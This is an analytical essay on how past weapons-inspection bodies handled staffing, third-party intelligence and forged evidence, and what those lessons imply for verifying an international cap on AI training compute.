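In early 1999 the Security Council asked a panel under Celso Amorim, Brazil's ambassador, how to restart inspections. Most of its 20 members came from the inspecting bodies themselves, eleven from UNSCOM and three from the IAEA. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) recommended inspections at least as intrusive as before, under a body with "a clear United Nations identity". The UN would employ staff directly wherever it could, buy its own monitoring equipment, analyse more samples itself and find a secure source of funding. The panel also said that governments should not use the inspections for any purpose outside the Council's resolutions.

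UNMOVIC adopted most of this. Under its organisational plan (United Nations, 2000), the UN would pay most of its staff, who came under Article 100 of the UN Charter. That article forbids staff to take instructions from any government and forbids governments to try to influence them. The chairman could accept an expert from a government free of charge only in special circumstances. For extra specialists, UNMOVIC trained a roster of people from more than 50 countries and gave them short UN contracts when it needed them.

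Blix, the former IAEA head who now led UNMOVIC, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that he would throw out anyone found to be working for another agency. UNMOVIC could accept intelligence from governments but would give none in return. He also said that he had not investigated what UNSCOM had done and saw no need to. UNMOVIC therefore designed its rules against infiltration without establishing how any infiltration had happened.

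UNMOVIC also assigned fieldwork and analysis to separate divisions. Under UNSCOM, the same small group had planned inspections, carried them out and judged the results. The main reason for the split was that busy inspectors had had little time to study what they collected. In principle, it could also limit how much a single disloyal employee knows, but UNMOVIC planned to rotate people between the divisions, which would have weakened that protection.

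UNMOVIC openly acknowledges the drawbacks. The planned rotation never worked because the two divisions competed for the same few experienced people. Few countries had specialists who had actually produced chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and the UN had to recruit them instead of borrowing them. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000. UNMOVIC kept perhaps a third of the experienced staff, and it had more than two years to train the others only because Iraq would not let inspectors in.

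UNMOVIC still depended on governments. It bought commercial satellite pictures that showed objects as small as 60 centimetres across, which it could compare with those governments supplied, but it still used American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft at no charge and borrowed equipment such as ground-penetrating radar. Its outside advisers served as individuals, but some of them voiced their governments' views.

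UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites between late November 2002 and March 2003, when the approaching war ended its work. It says its mix of nationalities made it impossible for Iraq to accuse every team of a hidden agenda. This is UNMOVIC's own assessment, and sixteen weeks in the field was too short to show whether an intelligence service could have infiltrated it.

### Refusing an inspector

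With UN contracts, the inspected state still has to trust the body's hiring. Another protection lets that state reject individuals it suspects. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency proposes inspectors by name, and the state may object then or at any time after accepting them. If it does, the agency must propose others. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to the board.

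Iran showed in September 2023 how a state can weaken inspections by rejecting inspectors. It withdrew its acceptance of several, including experts in uranium enrichment. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said Iran had removed about a third of the core group of most experienced inspectors assigned to the country. He called the decision disproportionate and unprecedented, but acknowledged that the agreement formally allowed it. Iran blamed political pressure from the United States, Britain, France and Germany.

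A right to refuse individual inspectors is still worth having, because a state with no lawful way to exclude one suspected spy may exclude everyone of that nationality, as Iraq did with the Americans. An AI treaty could make the right harder to abuse by copying the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets states object to inspectors in advance but not remove them from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. The treaty could also limit how many specialists in one field a state may refuse each year.

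### Which repairs would work for AI

An AI body would have a smaller pool of suitable people than UNMOVIC had. Its inspectors would need to tell from a data centre's records whether it trained a large model, and most people with that skill work, or used to work, for a few AI companies, chip designers, cloud providers and government agencies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 of them are willing to become inspectors: 24 Americans, 8 Chinese and 8 from elsewhere. If China refuses the Americans, the United States refuses the Chinese, and neither government trusts inspectors to check their home country, the same 8 people have to cover both countries, and each further refusal of one of them removes an eighth of the team.

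Employing inspectors directly would also work for an AI verification body, and Article 100 already bars instructions from any outside authority, whether a government or a company. It does less to prevent conflicts of interest over an inspector's next job. An inspector who hopes to join an AI company in two years may go easy on it, or bring it a rival's training methods. The body could impose a waiting period before inspectors join any company they have inspected or its competitors. That would make recruitment harder, because AI specialists who stay out of the industry for long fall behind faster than chemical weapons experts do.

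UNMOVIC's roster inspectors had other jobs when they were not inspecting. A similar roster would be risky for an AI body because some of its members would work for competitors of the inspected company. They could safely count chips, which reveals little, but permanent staff should handle the workload logs and code.

Separating operations from analysis would be more useful for an AI verification body than it was in Iraq, because inspectors visiting a capped data centre do not need its full logs and analysts reading the logs do not need its floor plan. With so few specialists, the body should expect the same fight over staff that UNMOVIC had.

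The verification body would also have to do the analysis itself. If it sent its logs to a member's intelligence agency, or ran them through an AI model on an American company's servers, an outsider would again decide what the inspectors learned, as the NSA did in 1998. It would be better to do the work in the jointly checked data centre that Harack and colleagues propose. They designed it to protect the inspected state's secrets, but it would also protect the inspectors' independence.

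Funding is a harder problem, because Iraqi oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC and an AI body would have no equivalent. It would probably depend on dues from its members, and the richest members would include the countries with the most data centres to inspect. Fixing dues for several years at a time would at least prevent a government from cutting its payments in response to one unwelcome report.

Buying equipment helped UNMOVIC because the satellite pictures it bought came from a commercial market. An AI body would have fewer suppliers. If its monitoring devices contained chips from the same country that designed the chips under inspection, another country might suspect that the devices had a hidden function, and the inspectors might not know whether they did. Hatt warned that an inspected state can credibly claim that outside technology is rigged. An AI body could not rebut that claim just by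 owning the device.

A partial answer is to let both sides choose devices at random and take them apart before the body installs the rest. Suppose a supplier delivers 100 devices and has tampered with five. If the examiners open 20, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one bad device. They must open 45 to reach 95 per cent, so the body must buy nearly twice as many as it will use. Even then, the method works only if the examiners can recognise a hidden function in a modern chip.

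## Using members' intelligence without serving their purposes

An inspectorate with its own staff and equipment still needs to know where to look. *The Role of International Monitoring, Inspection and Verification* (Blix, 2000) compares the IAEA's traditional inspectors to accountants at a bank, because they checked a state's list of its nuclear material against what was at the declared sites. They could ask for a special inspection elsewhere if they strongly suspected undeclared material, but no information that raised such a suspicion surfaced until 1992. Meanwhile, the agency missed Iraq's secret uranium enrichment programme.

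UNSCOM had much wider rights of access, but in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* (June 2003), Blix said that its searches had hardly ever uncovered anything Iraq was really concealing. Iraq had usually declared either the weapons or the sites.

Inspectors usually need third-party information (information about the inspected state from another government) to find a hidden site. The governments best placed to supply it often have aims of their own. In 2018 Israeli agents took half a ton of files on Iran's past nuclear weapons work out of Tehran. According to FDD (2019), an American institute that favours a hard line on Iran, the files identified facilities that the IAEA had not known about. Israel also used them to campaign against the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran.

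A verification body keeps control of the intelligence members give it if it alone decides what to do with a tip and the supplier gets nothing in return that other members do not get.

An AI body would need tips too. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concerns devices inside AI chips that would enforce agreed limits. It forecasts that states would still have their intelligence agencies search for cheating by looking for secret data centres, watching convertible factories and investigating front companies. But a government that finds a secret site may tell the inspectors late or never. One of the paper's own precedents is Israel's operation against a secret reactor in Syria. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in September 2007, but the IAEA did not receive the intelligence until the following April.

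### The one-way rule

UNMOVIC had a written rule against giving governments intelligence in return for theirs. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) quotes Blix's organisational plan: "the flow of intelligence must be one-way only". The plan still allowed inspectors to talk with the supplier of a tip to clarify it, for example by asking which building in a compound the supplier meant.

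Other provisions supported the rule. Under the United Nations plan, staff would often tell only colleagues who needed to know where and when inspections would take place, and share the data behind them only with those colleagues. That November, Blix told trainee inspectors that UNMOVIC would not eavesdrop electronically, even if the Security Council's resolutions permitted it. It would analyse any intelligence critically before using it. Inspectors who happened to learn about Iraq's conventional weapons were to keep that information to themselves.

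It is hard to tell how much trust the rule earned. Iraqi officials had often refused UNSCOM's inspectors entry to sites. They never refused UNMOVIC's inspectors, though they still occasionally accused them of spying. The threat of invasion probably explains most of that difference in access. Russia also had reservations about UNMOVIC. Its UN ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, wrote in 2000 that Russia's acceptance of UNMOVIC's work would depend on the form UNMOVIC's plans took.

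The intelligence was poor. Blix said in 2003 that his teams had gone to many sites suggested by intelligence agencies and found something at only three, none of it related to weapons of mass destruction. Many of the tips came from defectors. The Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* blames the United States for demanding faster inspections without supplying timely and reliable information, and adds that no such information turned out to exist. A one-way rule, which limits what leaves the body, does not keep out false intelligence.

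### What a visit gives away

The rule also has a gap, because a government that supplies intelligence can learn a lot by watching the inspectors. Suppose it names a building, and two days later its satellites show UN vehicles at the gate. It then knows the inspectors took the tip seriously. If their next report mentions no violation there, the government has reason to doubt its source, and perhaps other things the source has told it. UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council every three months, and the United States, which supplied some of the tips, had a permanent seat on the Council.

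Inspectors cannot easily hide their movements. Iraqi officials watched which way UNMOVIC's cars turned as they left headquarters, so some teams drove around Baghdad first to disguise their destination. A member state that supplies intelligence and has satellites would have a similar view without anyone on the ground.

Clarifying questions also reveal information to the member supplying the intelligence. An inspector who asks which of two buildings holds the equipment shows that the body does not know, and a year of such questions would show the supplier roughly how good the body's own sources are. A dishonest supplier could also send a tip it does not believe, to get inspectors into a building it is curious about.

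At least one AI proposal reverses the rule. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with a clause on American and Chinese verification efforts, under which the treaty's technical body would give the United States all the information it receives or generates. Washington might demand such a clause as a condition of joining. But if an inspected state regards the United States as a rival, all of its inspection data would reach that rival. In the worked example of a compute cap, the inspected state refused any inspection good enough to deter cheating when its rival would receive all the data.

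The same draft borrows a safer provision from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Each side may use its national technical means, such as satellites and signals collection, and promises not to interfere with the other's. Governments could then check on each other without using the inspectors' files.

### Why governments withhold evidence

Suppliers also worry about sharing intelligence. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Carnegie and Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma". A government that has caught a rival breaking a rule would gain politically by proving it (the incrimination benefit). But the proof may show how the government found out, and the rival and others can then change their behaviour to avoid detection (the adaptation cost). A dilemma exists only when both are present. A government with evidence against an ally, for instance, usually doesn't want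 to share it in the first place.

Disclosing intelligence can do serious harm. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders sent people back to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. In 1978 the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries put pressure on Pakistan, but they kept the information private.

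Carnegie and Carson see two problems with a government publishing its conclusion without the source. Inspectors cannot check or follow up a bare assertion, and other governments will distrust it because the accuser has a stake in the outcome. Showing the raw evidence only to allies does not solve the problem either, because the United States might trust Britain and Australia with it but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's board.

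They propose an organisation that takes in secret evidence, keeps it secure, has its own experts test it, and publishes conclusions without the sensitive details. If the organisation can send inspectors, it can cite what they find on site instead of the original tip, so it never has to reveal the source.

Sharing intelligence can be worthwhile even if the body cannot protect it perfectly. If a government would lose 10 points from the exposure of a source and gain 4 from proving the breach, sharing is worthwhile as long as the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members of his organisation expected a few states to hack into some of its systems. The members used them anyway, because the systems still kept out nearly everyone else.

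### Whether secrecy brought the IAEA more intelligence

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) tested the argument on the IAEA. They gathered evidence of intelligence that governments had disclosed to the agency and examined every known case of a country seeking nuclear weapons. Their replication data include documents from the CIA, the IAEA, the US National Archives and two research archives of government records. They compared the periods before and after the agency became better at protecting secrets, and concluded that the stronger protection led governments to share more intelligence and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities.

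The first result is plausible, but a comparison over time cannot show that secrecy was the cause. The Cold War ended in the same period, and Carnegie and Carson argue that its end made the agency's reforms possible. It may also have made governments more willing to share. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991 also gave everyone a new reason to look for other hidden programmes. However, Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts more specifically that governments will share more about rivals in particular, which a general improvement in relations would not obviously produce.

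Measurement is also difficult. Most intelligence sharing is secret, so archives contain only what governments later released or officials happened to mention. A fall in the number of suspected facilities might mean that fewer countries were cheating, or that the cheats had learned to hide better.

Carnegie and Carson warn that states that supply intelligence gain influence. A government can share what it knows about one country and withhold what it knows about another, and nobody outside that government can see what it is holding back. The inspectors may assess every tip fairly and still spend most of their time investigating the enemies of whichever states have the best satellites.

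### North Korea and the satellite images

The IAEA's first serious dispute over third-party information concerned North Korea. Its inspectors began checking the country's declaration in 1992. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, but the inspectors' measurements indicated that it had done so more than once and therefore had more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images then showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separation. In February 1993 the agency showed images to its Board of Governors, the member states that oversee it, and the board backed a special inspection.

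North Korea objected that the agency was using another state's intelligence. The objection had some merit. The intelligence came from the United States, with which North Korea had never signed a peace treaty, and North Korea said the sites were military, so American planners would have been interested in anything inspectors saw there.

The IAEA had a good answer, however. Its own measurements had already shown that North Korea's declaration was false, and the images only indicated where to look for the explanation. It also showed the images to the board, so that governments other than the supplier could judge the evidence. The agency did not adopt the supplier's conclusions either. The CIA and the Pentagon later decided that North Korea had one or two bombs, but Blix pointed out that the IAEA had never said so.

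North Korea still refused the special inspection, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Blix thought the episode was useful anyway. He argued that inspectors rarely catch a state red-handed, because a guilty state will deny them access first, but that the denial is "smoke" which alerts other governments. In this case the refusal led to talks and, in 1994, to an agreement to freeze the North Korean programme. The images helped the agency raise a credible alarm, though it never established how much plutonium North Korea had.

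### The quarrel over the State-level concept

By 2012 the dispute had spread from one country to the whole system of safeguards. The IAEA was developing the State-level concept, a method of planning inspections from all available information about a country as a whole. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) divides that information into three streams: what the state reports, what inspectors collect, and everything else, including news reports and whatever governments volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the streams because an error or a lie in one may conflict with the others.

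Many members did not understand the change. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012) says that the agency's specialists had been altering the system for years without explaining it, and had told members that each country would get its own non-negotiable set of inspections. In September 2012 the members asked the director general, Yukiya Amano, for a report explaining the change. He was in a weak position to reassure them. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) noted that he had won his post in 2009 by a slim majority, with Western support and against the wishes of developing countries. It added that he would be seeking re-election while his staff drafted the report.

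Russian diplomats called the new approach "intelligence-driven". According to Hibbs, they feared that bad information could give the United States and its allies a pretext for interfering in countries where Russia had interests. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, said that Western governments wanted a way into the national security affairs of developing countries.

Iran was complaining about a method that had caught it, since American intelligence had exposed its secret enrichment plant at Fordo in 2009. Russia's objection is harder to dismiss, because governments often degrade photographs before handing them over to hide what their cameras can do, which also makes the photographs harder to authenticate. Only a small circle sees the originals, and members outside it have to trust the agency's judgment.

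States that supply intelligence can also pressure the IAEA by leaking material to the press. In late 2012 the Associated Press published a document, which it attributed to Iran, with calculations of a nuclear explosion's yield. Officials from a country critical of Iran's programme had leaked it to strengthen the case against the programme. Hibbs thought that the IAEA had probably already seen the document and was still debating whether it was genuine. The leak made the accusation public while the agency could neither confirm nor deny that it knew of the document.

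Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues for sharing intelligence despite such risks. Intelligence agencies are flexible and good at detecting the first signs of cheating, but no state will let them in to check. International inspectors can go in because other states regard them as legitimate, but they seldom know where to go. Acton concludes that sharing is critical to effective verification and that governments should make it more common and less controversial.

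Acton's argument and Russia's objection are largely compatible. Acton argues that tips are needed to start investigations, whereas Russia worries that they will also decide the outcome. An AI body could use tips to start investigations but promise never to find a state in breach on third-party information alone. The IAEA has relied more on its leaders' judgment. Mohamed ElBaradei rejected intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear programme in 2003, and Amano accepted intelligence about Iran in 2011. A written standard would still require judgment, but members could see when a director had departed from the standard.

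### A tip about an undeclared data centre

Suppose a member of an AI verification body says it knows of a building in a rival country that holds 100,000 undeclared chips, and offers to share the details if the body promises to tell it what the inspectors find. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one in five such tips is correct.

If the body refuses a tip, it reveals no information. But 20 of every 100 tips it refuses would have led to a real site. After a refusal, the supplier may publish its accusation or act alone, as Israel did in Syria.

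Accepting would break the one-way rule. The inspectors would visit all 100 buildings and find the 20 real sites, but they would also enter and report back on 80 innocent buildings because a rival had named them. The supplier could use the inspectors to search any building it liked. An inspected state that realized this would have good reason to stop admitting them.

A better offer to a member that supplies intelligence is the body's regular report, at the same time as every other member gets it, and nothing more. Before any visit, the body looks for its own corroboration. Baker and colleagues suggest infrared satellite images and records from companies that supply data centres, which need many specialised components besides chips. Krawec proposes a database of open-source information on AI, modelled on one at the IAEA that collects new items twice a day for analysts to confirm or discard.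 Independent researchers could build it without any government's consent.

If these checks pick out 80 per cent of the real sites and 10 per cent of the innocent buildings, the inspectors make 24 visits instead of 100. They find 16 of the 20 real sites and enter 8 innocent buildings instead of 80.

The supplier could still learn whether its tip passed the body's checks by watching the building. To make that harder, the body picks a random date in the next three months and hides the visit among routine ones. Say the country has 200 buildings large enough to matter, and inspectors choose some by lot each quarter, giving this building a chance r of a routine visit. There is a 24 per cent chance that the body corroborates the tip, in which case it certainly visits. Otherwise, the chance of a visit remains r. If the supplier then sees inspectors arrive, the probability that its tip passed the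 checks is 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.76r).

| When inspectors go | Routine visits per quarter | r | Probability that the tip passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next day | 20 | 0.1% | Over 99% |
| Random date within the quarter | 20 | 10% | 76% |
| Random date within the quarter | 60 | 30% | 51% |
| Random date within the quarter | 100 | 50% | 39% |

The delay hides little unless the body makes many routine visits. A well-funded inspectorate should be able to make sixty a quarter in one country, since UNMOVIC averaged about eight inspections a day once it was fully operating in Iraq. Even then, if the quarter passes without a visit, the supplier can conclude that its tip failed the checks. The body could make that conclusion less certain by occasionally waiting longer.

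If the tip is true, waiting lets an illegal run continue. At the speeds in the running example, 100,000 chips need about 290 days to reach the cap, so a three-month delay would let the operator complete almost a third of the run. With 300,000 chips, the run would take about 97 days, and the inspectors might arrive when it was nearly over. The maximum delay should therefore be shorter for larger alleged sites.

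The delay also depends on keeping the tip secret from the inspected state. Blix said a few hours' warning would be enough to hide documents, though not to dismantle a missile programme. Similarly, a data centre's operator could erase the logs in an afternoon, though it would have trouble removing 100,000 chips unnoticed.

Corroboration and delay don't help when members withhold tips, and members will inform on their rivals but not their allies. Routine visits to buildings chosen by lot partly make up for this, because they also reach countries that nobody informs on. At 60 visits a quarter, an undeclared site among the 200 buildings would have about a 76 per cent chance of being visited at least once within a year.

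## Authentic evidence: forgeries, disputed samples and false data

Before inspectors act on a document, a chemical sample or a computer log, they have to decide how much to trust it. Evidence is authentic if it comes from its supposed source and nobody has altered it since. It is accurate if what it records is true, and complete if it leaves out nothing that would change the conclusion.

Evidence can be authentic, true or complete without being all three. A ministry may lie in a genuine letter, and someone may forge a letter about a sale that really happened. At the capped data centre, the company could hand over a genuine and accurate log of one training run while keeping no log of a second run in the same building.

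### The Niger papers

In 2002 the American and British governments said Iraq had been trying to buy uranium in Africa. Iraq already had about 550 tons of uranium material, but the IAEA checked it every year, so a secret purchase would have suggested a weapons programme. Part of the evidence was about half a dozen letters and messages between officials in Niger and Iraq.

A journalist from the Italian magazine *Panorama* gave the papers to the US embassy in Rome that October. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. The papers then received little attention, according to a chronology in the Office of the Vice President's *CIA Paper on Purported Iraq-Niger Uranium Deal*. The CIA did not keep a copy and discovered this only in January 2003, after State Department analysts had sent two messages warning of forgery. Those analysts had suspected forgery since October, according to the Arms Control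 Association's *Senate Panel Blasts Pre-War Intelligence*.

Jacques Baute, who led the IAEA's work in Iraq, asked Washington for details on 6 January. The United States supplied the papers and a briefing on 4 and 5 February, but warned, "We cannot confirm these reports and have questions regarding some specific claims." On 5 February Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, left the uranium claim out of his presentation to the Security Council because the CIA doubted it.

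Prospect's *Niger, lies and uranium* (2003), which relies largely on unnamed officials, reports that Baute's team recognised the fakes within a few hours. One letter, dated October 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Sources told CNN (2003) that this letter was on the paper of a 1980s military government, and that the president's signature on another letter looked "childlike".

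These tests of authenticity worked because the IAEA could compare the papers with genuine letters from Niger's government. The agency also asked both governments about the sale, and both denied it. Iraq said that one of its officials had toured several African countries, including Niger, in February 1999, and that this trip might have started the rumour. The sale was also implausible. A French company controlled Niger's two uranium mines and had sold their whole output in advance, so someone would have noticed 500 missing tons.

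The CIA could have run similar checks, but it was waiting for a translation. The translation arrived on 7 February and did not reproduce the errors of format and grammar that showed the originals were forged.

The IAEA gave its analysis to the Americans on 3 March. France had told them in November that it believed Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, so the two governments had seemed to confirm each other. Soon after receiving the analysis, the Americans learned that France had relied on the same forged papers as they had.

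On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the papers were "in fact not authentic" and that these specific allegations were unfounded. His statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, attributes the papers to "a number of States" without naming them. It lists the features the agency compared (form, format, contents and signatures) but not the mistakes it found, because publishing those would have helped future forgers. The press published several of the mistakes within a week.

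In the same statement, ElBaradei described a case where genuine records helped the inspected state. American officials suspected that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for uranium centrifuges. Iraq gave inspectors designs, purchase records and committee minutes to show that the tubes were for rockets. According to the minutes, the specifications kept changing because engineers had first tried to copy a few imported rockets, failed, and then revised the design under several committees. Inspectors checked this account against interviews and samples, and concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

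### Why exposing the forgery did not stop the war

The CIA accepted the finding within four days. Its paper *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003) does not dispute the finding, and adds that the United States had told the IAEA of its concerns about the documents. The invasion still began on 20 March.

One reason is that the case for war never depended on the papers. The CIA said in April that the uranium reports had not been essential to its judgement that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Another is that senior officials did not trust the IAEA on Iraq. In NBC News' *Interview with Vice-President Dick Cheney* (2003), broadcast on 16 March, Cheney said that ElBaradei "frankly is wrong" and that the agency had consistently underestimated or missed what Saddam Hussein was doing. The agency had indeed missed Iraq's secret enrichment programme before 1991. Cheney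 also argued that even if Saddam gave up every weapon, he would start again once the world looked away, an argument that no inspection result could have answered.

Britain kept defending its own version of the claim that Iraq had sought uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) quotes Tony Blair as saying that Britain had relied on separate intelligence, apparently about the Iraqi visit of 1999. This was possible in principle, because Iraq could have asked about uranium even though the contract was forged. But in May 2004 an IAEA spokesman told a British member of parliament that the agency had received no information that appeared to rest on anything but the forged papers.

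### The alleged studies in Iran

The IAEA had a harder problem with Iran. In 2005 it learned of documents, which it called the alleged studies, about work on a uranium compound, testing high explosives and redesigning a missile nose cone to carry a new payload. The United States had obtained the documents and did not explain how it got them.

The agency showed Iran some of this material in 2008. According to the IAEA (2011), Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some names of people, places and organisations, but concentrated on faults in form and format and called the documents forgeries. Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, argued that Washington had never handed over the originals because it had none (International Business Times, *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*).

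Comparing form and format had exposed the Niger papers as forgeries, but it could settle little about the Iranian documents, because genuine Iranian military files were secret and held by the government under suspicion. Formatting errors are also weaker evidence of forgery in a copy, because someone may have retyped the text or removed details to protect a source. Iran's confirmation of the names does not prove much either, since a competent forger would use real names.

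The IAEA therefore relied on consistency. In 2011 it judged the information "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources, including several governments, the agency's own work and Iran, and because the technical details, names and dates agreed. The IAEA (2015) repeated this reasoning in its final assessment. The method is reasonable, but it depends on the sources being independent, and the American and French reports on Niger were not.

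Critics focused on where the documents came from. The journalist Gareth Porter argued that the whole collection was fraudulent. IPS's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) makes a similar case about a later document on explosives experiments. That document appeared in early 2008, soon after an American intelligence estimate that had damaged Israel's case against Iran. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, told IPS that ElBaradei had doubted the document, which had no chain of custody. The timing is suspicious but does not prove forgery. Porter wrote regularly for IPS, so the two criticisms are not independent.

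Another document had stronger authentication. Iran admitted that a smuggling network had given it 15 pages on turning uranium compounds into metal and shaping the metal into hemispheres, which are components of a bomb. Pakistan confirmed that it had an identical document. Nobody disputed the document's authenticity after that, but it did not show that Iran had followed the instructions, which Iran said it had never asked for.

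### The warhead fragments

Physical samples can be just as contentious. In 1991 Iraq destroyed missile warheads without inspectors present, and it later insisted that it had never filled any warhead with the nerve agent VX. UNSCOM dug up fragments of the warheads, and in June 1998 a US Army laboratory reported that some carried chemicals that VX leaves when it breaks down. Iraq accused the Americans of tampering.

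UNSCOM sent further fragments to laboratories in France and Switzerland. The Swiss found no trace of nerve agent. The French found a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent, though not necessarily from VX.

These results differed but did not contradict each other. The French and Swiss laboratories had not tested the fragments behind the first American result, and all the metal had spent years in the ground, so a clean fragment from one warhead did not show that another had been empty. All three laboratories also found residues of decontaminating chemicals, which did not fit Iraq's account of what the warheads had held, and UNSCOM's experts concluded that October that Iraq still had something to explain. But the most damaging result had come from the US Army, six months before the United States bombed Iraq, and Iraq had no agreed way to test its claim of tampering.

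### How the OPCW protects a sample

The OPCW tries to prevent this kind of dispute by combining a chain of custody, the documented record of who held the evidence at each moment, with split samples and independent laboratories.

1. Inspectors take the sample, or watch the inspected state's staff take it. They record the place and time, number the container and close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it.
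2. The inspected state keeps a portion, so that it can run its own tests and challenge the result.
3. At each handover, the people involved sign for the container and check the seal.
4. Staff at the OPCW's own laboratory in the Netherlands divide the material again. They add control samples under code numbers, some clean and some containing a known chemical.
5. At least two outside laboratories analyse the coded set. The OPCW uses only laboratories that pass its regular tests, and one that reports a chemical that isn't there fails.
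6. The OPCW compares the results with each other and with the controls, and keeps some sealed material for a repeat.

Chain of custody and split samples guard against different errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each laboratory wrongly reports nerve agent in 5 per cent of clean samples. If their mistakes are independent, two laboratories will both be wrong about a clean sample 0.25 per cent of the time. But if there is also a 1 per cent chance that someone contaminates the material before inspectors divide it, every laboratory will then report the same false result. The total chance of a false finding is about 1.2 per cent with two laboratories and 1.0 per cent with three, so better seals would help far more than a third laboratory.

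A chain of custody also starts only when inspectors receive the sample. If a witness hands them a bottle of soil, the record cannot show what happened to it the day before. And none of these steps can settle how to interpret measurements that all sides accept, which was a large part of the dispute over the OPCW's findings on Douma, in Syria.

Computer files are easier to share than metal fragments because every copy is identical. The inspected state, the verification body and a third party could each keep a copy of the same log. Sharing model weights is riskier, since each extra copy creates another opportunity for theft.

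### How much an accusing document should count

A short calculation shows why the ease of forgery matters so much. All the numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 10 per cent of states under inspection cheat, and that a damning document would appear with chance 0.5 if a state cheats and 0.05 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an accused state is cheating is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.53

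In a group of 1,000 states where 100 cheat, incriminating documents might turn up against 50 of the cheats and 45 of the 900 honest states. Such a document would raise the chance that a state is cheating from 10 to about 53 per cent. If easier forgery increased the share of honest states with a document against them from 5 to 25 per cent, 225 honest states would have one, and a document would raise the chance of cheating to only about 18 per cent.

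| Evidence | Cheats it points to, of 100 | Honest states it points to, of 900 | Chance that an accused state is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One document, forgery hard | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| One document, forgery easy | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| Two independent documents, forgery easy | 25 | 56 | 31% |
| One document that passed tests, forgery easy | 45 | 45 | 50% |

The last row assumes that the body's tests catch 80 per cent of false documents and wrongly reject 10 per cent of genuine ones. Tests this accurate recover nearly all the lost value. If they catch only 40 per cent of false documents, the figure drops to 25 per cent.

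Easy forgery also helps a cheating state, which can more convincingly dismiss the 50 genuine documents as fakes.

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. A government that already puts the chance of cheating at 90 per cent will barely change its mind when one document turns out to be false. Cheney's reaction in March 2003 fits that pattern.

### Invented logs

An AI verification body would rely on digital records more than any earlier inspection body did, and the company under inspection would produce most of them. The company could fake a log to show that its chips were answering users' questions when they were training a forbidden model.

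Digital signatures guard against some forgeries. A computer first calculates a file's hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character. A chip in the computer then signs the hash with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It does not prove that the file's contents are true, because a company that controls the software could make a genuine chip sign an invented log.

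The key may also leak. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that AI chips had not had enough real-world testing to be trusted against a well-resourced government. In October 2025 university researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. They attached equipment costing under $1,000 to a server's memory and recovered keys that Intel processors use to prove what software they are running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the operator of an inspected data centre always has.

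Signatures protect authenticity, but inspectors have to test accuracy separately, by repeating some of the declared work or through cryptographic spot checks. The hardest problem in Iraq was showing that declarations were complete. UNMOVIC concluded that proving a negative is in many cases "a mission impossible". Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Verifying Arms Control Agreements* that he had warned governments against treating weapons "not accounted for" as weapons that existed. When his inspectors found a dozen empty chemical warheads, he could not tell the Security Council whether they belonged to a hidden stock or were debris from the past.

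A compute cap makes completeness easier to judge, because a known number of chips can do only a limited amount of work. The site's 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, and a run that reaches the cap uses about 694 million. Suppose the company declares a run that stopped at 80 per cent of the cap, or 556 million chip-hours. That leaves 320 million for other work, and continuing the run up to the cap would take 139 million. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for at least 181 million of the remaining hours, too few are left to exceed the cap. Scher and Thiergart describe this kind of argument but call it non-trivial for most methods of classifying work. The argument also fails if the building holds chips that nobody counted.

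### Replayed readings

An operator could also record a week of power readings during legal work and play them back during an illegal run. The Stuxnet malware did something similar at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in the late 2000s, feeding recorded normal readings into the control system while it damaged centrifuges.

To prevent replay, the body can send the sensor an unpredictable number and require it to include that number in its next signed reading. An old recording will not contain the number. A tamper-evident case shows whether anyone has opened the device to take its key.

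Together these measures prove that an intact sensor took a reading after the request arrived, but not that it was measuring the right thing. Someone could put a screen in front of a camera or run a cable around a power meter. Inspectors can make such tricks harder by comparing several kinds of sensor, since a false power reading would also have to match the heat leaving the building and the traffic between the chips. They would still need to visit occasionally to see what each sensor is attached to.

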